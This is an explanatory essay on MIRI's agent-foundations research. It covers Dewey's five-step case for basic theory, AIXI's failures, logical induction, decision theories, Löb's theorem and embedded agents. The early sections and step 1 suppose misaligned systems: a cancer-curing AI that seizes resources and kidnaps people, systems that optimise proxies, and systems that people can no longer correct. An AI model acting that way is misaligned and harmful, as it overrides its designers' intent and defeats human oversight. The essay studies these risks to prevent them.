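# The Case for Basic Research on How AI Agents Should Reason and Decide

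## The argument in five steps and where it came from

Researchers in highly reliable agent design (HRAD), a branch of AI safety, try to describe the basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. The field is now more often called agent foundations, a broader term that also covers theoretical work on what agents are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started the programme. MIRI's researchers held that nobody has a satisfying theory of how an advanced AI system should reason and choose, and that people who build such a system without one will probably make catastrophic mistakes.

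Daniel Dewey (2017) gives the clearest short statement of that argument in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, though he doubted the argument himself. He led technical AI safety work at a grant-maker that had to decide how much money to give MIRI.

### Agents, alignment and misalignment

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. A chess program is a narrow agent that reads the board and picks moves to win. A program that reads a customer's e-mail, searches for flights and buys a ticket is also an agent, but its actions have wider effects because they involve other people's computers and a bank account.

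Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, define AI alignment as the technical problem of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable systems so that they produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". A system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its designers intended. MIRI used the term more strictly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" only if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A system that did exactly what a tyrant built it to do could therefore meet Rice and Manheim's definition without meeting MIRI's.

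Misalignment is also different from misunderstanding. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer that steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but that condition depends on a great deal of shared culture that nobody wrote into the goal. A more intelligent system might work out what the designers meant and still have no motive to act on it, just as people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable don't give up contraceptives as a result. The designers therefore have to build in the motive as well as the understanding.

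HRAD is one of several approaches to alignment. Others include interpretability, which studies what goes on inside trained systems, and value learning, in which a system infers what people want from examples. All of them are meant for systems more capable than people, unlike near-term safety work such as making self-driving cars crash less often.

### How one can build a reasoner without a theory of reasoning

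Most developers of today's AI train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers until the outputs score well. They do not write the rules by which the network reasons, so they have to discover its reasoning afterwards, as far as they can. They can therefore build a system that reasons without knowing what good reasoning is, or why the system's reasoning should hold up in a situation that its training never covered.

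Soares and Fallenstein explain the gap with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears could represent the steps of Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply is even less determined. The argument was intelligent but wrong. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, in which a machine sets out the possible lines of play as a branching tree and works back from the endings. No computer can build the full tree, but his description specifies what a practical program has to approximate. Without it, a programmer can only observe that a shortcut has won games so far, and cannot ask why it ought to work.

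MIRI wanted to do for intelligence in general what Shannon had done for chess. Soares and Fallenstein argue that justified confidence in a system requires a precise understanding of both the problem it is meant to solve and why that particular system will solve it. Work on why a real machine succeeds has to wait until one exists, but work on stating the problem could start in 2014.

They claimed that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come before application, and that the ordinary course of AI research might not deliver them in time. They did not claim that powerful AI depends on these insights. Engineers might well reach superintelligence with heuristics that they poorly understand, and in many fields application has come before theory.

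### MIRI and its funder up to 2017

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years it mostly wrote and spoke about the problem, and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research.

The next year, Soares and Fallenstein published an agenda that divides the problem into three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues its goals, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early mistakes are inevitable. HRAD is the work on the first challenge, reliability. It covers four of the agenda's six topics: world-models for an agent that is part of the world, decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. Reliability got the most space because it had the most questions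 that researchers could already work on.

The authors left program verification out of their topics, though they thought it crucial, because plenty of people were already studying it. They also preferred problems that people could not safely hand over to AI systems later. For example, an engineer who knows probability theory might ask a machine to find better approximations to ideal Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Without that theory, the engineer would struggle to say what "good ways to revise confidence" means, and so could not check the answer. The post *MIRI's Approach* also assumes that any highly reliable AI system would need at least some components that people had built from the ground up.

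The grant-maker was Open Philanthropy, which announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). In August 2016 it recommended $500,000 for MIRI, which reported this in September as its largest grant to date (MIRI 2016). Open Philanthropy said it made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had formed these reservations after technical advisers and outside academics reviewed five pieces of MIRI's work, and it decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Dewey alone had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safer AI. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the research and MIRI had worked on the subject for years when hardly anyone else did.

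In May 2016, MIRI announced a second agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning, to pursue alongside its original one. Others were also trying to state the case for HRAD. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) points to a write-up of the key motivations by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Dewey's write-up was public by early July. He reported that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to state detailed cases for the research, through conversations with MIRI, internal discussion and successive drafts. These hours are counted separately from his 100 hours of study in 2016. The detailed versions did not persuade the staff and did not seem to capture what MIRI believed, so he used a simpler one instead.

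Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI in October 2017, recommending $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to an outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of a MIRI result on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy still remained sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions.

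### The five steps

In paraphrase, the case that Dewey found most compelling runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI systems will affect the world enormously, and with many plausible designs people will be unable to step in once the system has become capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide do not, at bottom, know what they are doing. They will probably make many mistakes in the design.
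3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to leave it catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe. The right way to reach advanced AI that behaves well is to understand it deeply, and the place to begin is with that description.
5. The case does not depend on any particular way of failing, or on matching particular failures to particular research problems. It depends on the value of fundamental understanding as a protection against "unknown unknowns", the ways of failing that nobody has thought of.

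A "satisfying description" is an account that answers every basic question about reasoning and deciding, even if it ignores how much computing it would take. Dewey expected the parts of such an account to fit together into the full design of an idealised agent, and he hoped for an explanation of why no other account would suffice.

The wording comes from a critic, Dewey, who credited it to himself and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Dewey said that he had often come away from conversations with MIRI without crisply articulated reasons. An objection to a particular phrase, such as the word "minor" in step 3, may therefore apply only to Dewey's phrasing and not to MIRI's own view. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, did reply in public that steps 2 and 3 were "a decent summary of why we prioritize HRAD research". But he reworded step 3 to place the danger in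 early choices that look small and make a system very hard to align, and he would have emphasized unknown unknowns less than step 5 does.

Dewey also framed the case as a plea for basic science, with physicists and mathematicians as precedents. The write-up was still circulating in August 2026, when *What just happened?*, a long retrospective on the discussion site LessWrong, linked to it. Commenters there were still arguing over whether a compact theory of intelligence is possible.

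### What would have to be false

The five steps are claims of different sorts, and different evidence counts against each.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Huge impact, no later intervention | Prediction | People keep the power to stop or correct very capable systems |
| 2. No theory, many mistakes | Empirical generalisation, which the argument extends to AI | Builders without a theory avoid or repair most serious mistakes by trial and testing |
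| 3. Minor mistakes are catastrophic | Prediction | Minor mistakes mostly produce systems that fail harmlessly, or visibly |
| 4. Catastrophe is likely, so begin with the theory | Inference from steps 1 to 3, then a claim about method | Some other safeguard works, or the theory cannot be found or used |
| 5. The value lies in general understanding | Claim about method | Theory helps only against failures that somebody has already identified |

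There is already evidence about step 2, because engineers have built many things before anyone could explain them. The two predictions, about loss of control and the consequences of small mistakes, concern machines more capable than any that existed in 2017. Researchers can only partly test these predictions on later systems.

The number of mistakes also links steps 2 and 3. Suppose a design contains *n* mistakes, each with an independent chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With twenty mistakes and a 5% chance each, that is about 64%. Step 3 as Dewey worded it is therefore stronger than necessary, since the argument also works with mistakes that are individually unlikely to be fatal, if there are enough of them. But if testing exposes eighteen of the twenty and the designers repair those, the chance drops to about 10%. These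 numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the risk depends on the mistakes that remain when nobody can step in any more, which is where step 1 becomes relevant.

Soares and Fallenstein had a reason to distrust the optimistic figure. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillator. It produced a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have found that solution. If testers and designers overlook the same things, mistakes are not independent, and the ones that survive testing may all be of the kind that nobody knew to look for, although one circuit is not enough to establish how common such cases are.

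The weakest join is inside step 4. Suppose that steps 1 to 3 are all true. It follows that building advanced AI without a satisfying description is very dangerous. It does not yet follow that researchers should go and look for the description, since that also requires that one exists, that people can find it in time, and that it applies to the machines they actually build. Rice and Manheim bring these conditions into the open by writing the case for HRAD as a logical expression. In slightly simplified form:

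The argument for basic research on how AI agents should reason and decide depends on AI safety mattering and on safety work on machine learning being unlikely to succeed. It also requires at least one of three claims to be true: (a) an imprecise theory of rationality helps with alignment, (b) a precise theory exists and people can use it for alignment, or (c) a precise theory can predict the behaviour of any agent.

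The condition about machine learning does not appear in Dewey's five steps. Someone who rejects it can accept every danger in steps 1 to 3 and still fund other work. The argument needs only one of the three routes in the bracket to work. Someone who thinks no exact theory of rationality exists can still accept the route through an imprecise theory, in which researchers become less confused about agents and so align them better. MIRI calls this "deconfusion". A reader who accepts the dangers but thinks that neither these routes nor other safety work can succeed has an argument for not building such systems.

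Dewey accepted softened versions of much of the case. He agreed that existing formal models of reasoning are unsatisfying, that certain advanced systems will reach a point after which nobody can intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they have a description of what it is doing that gives them confidence in its alignment. But he doubted that this description had to come from HRAD. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason from human examples and feedback, and given such alternatives, he put the chance that mature HRAD work would help significantly at around 10%.

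## What a satisfying theory of reasoning and choice would contain

In 2000, Marcus Hutter published a complete description of an ideal agent, called AIXI, in which a single formula specifies how the agent learns and acts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses AIXI partly as a foil and partly as an inspiration. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand how such an agent works, and they want the same understanding of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Much of MIRI's work on reliability starts from cases where AIXI fails.

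### The best existing ideal and where it fails

AIXI combines two older ideas. One is expected utility, the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty:

EU(a) = Σ{o} P(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(o) is a number for how much the agent values it. Σ{o} means the sum over all outcomes o. Suppose a walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.3. She values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and a walk with an umbrella at 8 in any weather. The sum is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for leaving the umbrella at home and 8 for taking it, so she takes it.

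The rule needs probabilities but does not supply them. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general source for them in 1964, now known as Solomonoff induction:

M(x) = Σ{p : U(p) = x…} 2^(−ℓ(p))

The string x is everything the agent has seen so far, written in bits. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and p is a program for it. The sum covers every program whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about what produces the data, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. After a long run of 010101, nearly all the weight lies on short programs that keep printing 01.

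This predictor has a strong guarantee. If some program generates the sequence without any randomness, the number of wrong predictions stays below a multiple of the length of the shortest such program, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recount. Hutter's step was to let the agent act as well as predict:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

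At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. The current step is k and the last is m. Each q is a program that might be the agent's environment. The final sum includes only the programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Read from right to left, the formula weights every environment that fits the history by its simplicity, multiplies by the total reward still to come, averages over what the agent might observe, and assumes the agent will choose well at each later step. "Arg max" picks the action with the highest result.

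No computer can carry out this calculation, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce the required output. A theorist can still learn from a model that nobody could run, as programmers did from Shannon's full tree of chess moves. Demski and Garrabrant's main objection is that AIXI relies on being much bigger than its environment, so that it can represent every possible environment. An agent inside the world cannot approximate that procedure, because it has different problems to solve.

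AIXI is also separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in the environment can alter AIXI's decision procedure. AIXI also cannot represent itself, because its hypotheses are all computable environments and AIXI is not computable. For the same reason, no hypothesis contains a second agent like it.

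The fourth failure concerns the choice of the universal computer U, which determines which programs count as short. This choice hardly matters for Solomonoff induction, because changing U changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, even a bad one. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, this prior puts weight 1/2 on a special environment and ε/2 on the ordinary mixture of environments, for some small ε. The special environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture until the agent departs from the policy, after which it gives zero reward forever.

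An agent that obeys the policy never sees evidence against this threat, so its belief in the threat never changes. It estimates that disobedience is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, that is about 0.09, so the agent keeps obeying any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.1. It could sit in a corner for its whole life and still be perfectly rational by AIXI's standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

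More exploration helps with bad priors. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent occasionally draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a reason AIXI may fail to learn to act optimally, and exploration as the way to alleviate the problem. But a real agent that tries everything will also try things it cannot survive, a risk that the proofs about long-run learning do not account for.

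### Logical uncertainty

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π after the decimal point would give it about a 10% chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If it is not a 7, the probability must be 0. The theory therefore gives the right answer only for a reasoner who has already done the calculation.

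Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. It also arises outside mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated contraption that sends a ball into one of two chutes. An engineer may know every part of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out. An agent considering the consequences of a plan is in the same position.

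If a reasoner enforces the law about implications only after somebody has proved the implication, it still lacks a rule for what the probability should be before the proof, which is when it needs one. Spreading probability over possible truths of mathematics and crossing out whatever turns out to be false also fails. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a rich mathematical theory, so the starting set contains no correct hypothesis, and beliefs can swing back and forth forever as proofs come in.

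*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day n means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems.

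The traders are computer programs that place orders based on the prices. A trader's computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and earn 50 cents on every share bought after the theorem appeared. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

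The digits of π show how strongly this one condition constrains prices. Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 7 cents for ever larger n, and a simple trader buys each share. If about one digit in ten is a 7, the shares pay 10 cents on average, so the trader gains an average of 3 cents a share and its total profit grows without limit. At 13 cents, it would sell instead. It can exploit the market unless prices settle at 10 cents. If somebody found a fast way to predict the digits, a trader could use it, and prices would have to come to match its predictions.

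Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm lists all the permitted traders, gives each one a budget, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On each day n, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth is. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most a dollar.

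Such prices exist even for self-referring sentences, because the algorithm requires a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. One example is "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents", which is worth buying at 40 cents and worth selling at 50 cents. A trader that buys at one price and sells at the other must do neither at some price in between.

The paper derives many results from this one criterion. The prices converge to a consistent set of probabilities. The inductor learns to assign high probabilities promptly to any sequence of theorems that a fast program can generate, however long their proofs are. It also learns what its own current beliefs are, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

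Nobody can use the algorithm in practice because it finds its prices by brute-force search while the number of traders grows every day. Also, for any logical inductor, however efficient, no computable function can calculate how long it will take for the price of a provable sentence to get close to $1 and stay there. Such a function could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible. A user who looks up a price on a given day therefore cannot generally know how far it still has to move. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

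Research on logical induction has defined what good long-run reasoning about logic could mean and proved that some program achieves it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on the method, calls it the crown jewel of the subject. The paper also points out that even sentences nobody can ever prove or refute get sensible probabilities, because traders can profit from inconsistent prices as well as from proofs. What a reasoner with a fixed budget should believe by a fixed date is still an open question. An agent also has to choose what to think about, which a logical inductor does not do.

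### Decision theory

Even an agent with excellent beliefs needs to know what "would happen" if it took each of its possible actions. A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program shows why this is difficult. The copies are in separate rooms and can't send messages, and each either cooperates or defects. The agent's points come first in each cell.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
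|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **The agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its own physical act causes. That act cannot affect the copy in the other room, so the agent treats the copy's move as fixed. Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This is 1 + q more than cooperating, so the agent defects whatever the value of q. The copy runs the same program, so it also defects, and each earns 1.

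Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own act as evidence about the world. The agent therefore cooperates, because the copy will certainly make the same choice, and the agent gets 3 if both cooperate but 1 if both defect.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposed a third rule. The agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, wherever that procedure is running. Both machines run the same procedure, so the agent gets 3 if the procedure outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", and it therefore also cooperates.

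| Theory | What the agent compares | Choice | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects of its own act, with the copy's move held fixed | Defect | 1 |
| Evidential | What each act would be evidence of | Cooperate | 3 |
| Functional | Results of each output of the shared program | Cooperate | 3 |

A defender of causal decision theory can answer that defecting earns more against any given move by the copy, and that the agent was just unlucky in its opponent. Philosophers have not settled this dispute. The result is still awkward for a designer, because two machines that run the same code, and know it, end up with 1 point each when they could have earned 3 each.

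The evidential agent earns as much here but chooses badly in other problems. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) discusses the toxoplasmosis problem, in which a parasite harms people and makes them fond of cats, but petting a cat is harmless. An evidential agent would refuse to pet a cat because petting one would be evidence that the agent is infected, even though refusing does nothing to cure an infection. According to the same paper, an evidential procedure also cannot decide an ordinary prisoner's dilemma without explicit probabilities for the common causes of the two players' decisions.

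Functional decision theory is also incomplete, because it lacks a method for working out how likely an opponent who is only similar to the agent is to make the same decision. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers decisions that match 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and defecting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Cooperating is better as long as the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%, but this calculation takes that chance as given. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether another machine should count as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or gives the same answer 98% of the time.

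A satisfying theory would have to say what would be true of other programs if a given program produced an output that it does not in fact produce. Researchers call such a supposition a logical counterfactual. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines functional decision theory with a causal diagram in which the agent intervenes on its decision rule rather than on its single act. The definition assumes a diagram in which the behaviour of a copy of the agent depends on that rule, and the paper says that drawing one would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

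The trouble also arises without copies, because an agent that knows its own code may be able to work out what it will do. If it is certain that it will not take action A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of any result B given A is P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0, which is undefined. A designer can avoid this by making the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what follows. Demski and Garrabrant respond with the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. Stealing on a rare random impulse might not hurt the agent's chances, since the interviewer cannot predict it, but a policy of stealing would lose it the job. Random actions can therefore mislead the agent about what would happen if it took the same actions deliberately.

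In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which deals with a related problem, the agent does what it would have committed to before it learned anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high and she loses $1 on it, so she loses an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore keeps even a low card hidden. The theory works if her earlier self could foresee every situation. A reasoner who is still discovering the consequences of what she knows cannot do that, and nobody has a good way to combine the updateless rule with logical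 uncertainty.

Researchers know which answer they want when two programs are exact copies, but they lack a general procedure that yields it. Work on AIXI has met the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter found that the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world turns it into a kind of evidential decision theorist, because each action it takes changes its beliefs about what sort of world produces such actions. A variant seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning. The way a designer defines the agent's beliefs therefore affects which decision theory it follows, which the designer might not expect.

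### Vingean reflection

Soares and Fallenstein thought that people might create a superintelligent system indirectly, by building a less capable system that improves itself or constructs a successor. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system judges the second. It cannot do this by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because a successor it could predict that fully would not be smarter than it. MIRI's researchers named the problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. People handle a small version of this problem when they plan a route through an unfamiliar city and leave the individual steps to their later selves.

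The natural place to look for very high confidence is formal proof. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T proves P. To see why, suppose that T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P. Since the enlarged system would be inconsistent only if T proved P, it can also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Adding "P is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves P.

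Now take an agent that acts only when T proves the action safe, and that is considering a successor built on the same principle.

1. The successor will act whenever it finds a proof in T that an action is safe.
2. The agent cannot check these actions one by one, because it does not know in advance which proofs the successor will find.
3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. For each statement P about safety, it needs T to prove □P → P.
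4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only for statements P that T already proves.
5. If T gave the guarantee for every statement, it would have to prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

The agent can therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions only where T already proves them, even though it wanted a successor in order to reach conclusions it had not reached itself. This is the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of its own present reasoning.

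It could accept a successor with weaker axioms, whose soundness T does prove. But that successor would then need a still weaker one, so the axioms would weaken with each generation. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced the name "tiling agents" for designs that can approve successors like themselves without this weakening, as one tile follows another across a floor. The 2013 paper on paradoxes describes two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

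Simply making the agent trust its later self more creates a different failure. Suppose it has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. If it trusts its later self without a reason, it can leave the job for tomorrow, and tomorrow it can do the same. It never presses the button, though its reasoning contains no contradiction. A theory of Vingean reflection has to avoid both this procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle.

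Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to choose wrongly in a simple decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 gives more, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 note I get $5, and if I take the $10 note I get $0". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so an agent with enough time to search always takes the $5.

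Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein cite work by Bárász and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code before they play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Each program then gets 3 points, even if the two are not copies of each other, and a program that always defects cannot exploit them.

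Some of the obstacle disappears when agents use probabilities instead of proofs. Logical inductors learn to trust their own future beliefs while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. However, an agent also needs to trust its successor's actions. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that the positive results on action covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an outcome above some threshold rather than the best one.

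Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three common assumptions: that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs in a single step of inference, that they believe they have the beliefs they have, and that they believe whatever the logic proves. Once sentences can refer to themselves, these assumptions yield Löb's theorem, and the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that engineers can establish chosen properties of a system that keeps rewriting itself. Proving a chosen property requires less than proving that all the successor's reasoning is sound, so it may be possible even when the broader proof is not.

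*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes tiling agents and Vingean reflection as studies of how an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative to change. It also derives a failure that trust in proofs does not address. A system can keep its goals and still get worse at what its designers wanted, because it improves its score on a proxy for the real objective. There are now several ways around Löb's theorem in restricted settings, but nobody has a design for an agent with realistic limits that can approve a more capable successor for good reasons and keep choosing the best action it can find.

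### Embedded world-models

An embedded agent has to find itself in its own model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and treat himself as separate from it and unchanging. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold even one full description of it, let alone every possible one. A full description would also have to include Emmy and the model in her head, and describing them would take as much room as Emmy herself.

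Self-reference can make an accurate model of the world impossible even for an agent with enough room to store one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker charting a road that is still being built, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build something different. No map can be accurate, because the builders respond to whatever it shows. Agents that predict one another can end up in the same position. In rock-paper-scissors, game theorists resolve this by having each player choose each move with a probability of one third, so that correctly predicting the odds doesn't help the opponent. This gives the players a consistent picture of each other but does not explain how they could learn it.

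MIRI researchers solved an idealised version of the learning problem with reflective oracles. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle cannot answer such questions about machines that use it. A reflective oracle can, because it answers at random only when any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version excellent and perhaps underrated. A program can approximate one such oracle more and more closely, though it never finishes. No one has shown that the original AIXI can be approximated even in this way.

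Wyeth and Hutter also tested the more direct approach mentioned above, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's weights to the whole history and treats the agent's own actions as data to explain. They gave it a very simple environment, which returns the agent's last action as its reward. An adversary can choose a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one fixes this in every environment without randomness, but whether it also works in random environments is an open problem. It is also not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself, so the result does not prove that the direct approach fails in practice.

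Other proposals treat the agent more fully as part of its environment. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own future choices as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Orseau and Ring's 2012 model goes furthest: the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends universal induction to several agents that learn about one another.

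Bayesian learning gives its best guarantees when the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. A weaker guarantee still holds without it. If the agent starts by giving some predictor a weight of 1/1024, its own predictions can be worse than that predictor's by at most 10 bits in total, since 2¹⁰ = 1024. But the agent's beliefs may keep shifting forever between bad hypotheses, and it may be badly wrong about causes, which matter most when it acts.

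In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy addresses this directly by looking for agents with provable guarantees about what they can learn and how well they will then do. In her infra-Bayesian approach, an agent uses sets of probability distributions where a Bayesian would use a single one, and picks the action whose worst-case expected result is best. A hypothesis can then describe only part of the world, so the agent does not need to contain a full model of it. In 2021, Kosoy extended the approach to agents inside a physical universe. Wyeth and Hutter consider the extended theory a more extreme departure from AIXI than their own and leave it out of their comparison.

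Even the best of these models leave two gaps. First, reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter cannot say how it would treat improvements to its own reasoning. The second gap concerns goals. Soares and Fallenstein give the simple example of a system meant to produce as much diamond as possible, with "diamond" specified as an arrangement of atoms. The system's best model of the world may be a program that contains nothing labelled "atom", or it may describe quantum physics, in which the atoms of the original specification do not appear as such. The system needs some way to identify diamonds in that model and in each better model that replaces it. Researchers can state this problem, called ontology identification, but have no general solution.

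## How a theory could prevent mistakes, including those nobody has foreseen

An unknown unknown is a way of failing that nobody has thought of by the time the designers settle the design. The designers cannot estimate its probability or write a test for it, and any margin they leave that covers it does so by luck. Whether a failure counts as an unknown unknown depends on the date and on whose knowledge is included. If an engineer described the failure in a journal ten years ago, a team that never read the journal is also ignorant of it, but that team needs to search the existing literature rather than develop a new theory. Step 5 of Dewey's case, which rests the value of theory on protection against unknown unknowns, concerns failures that nobody has thought of.

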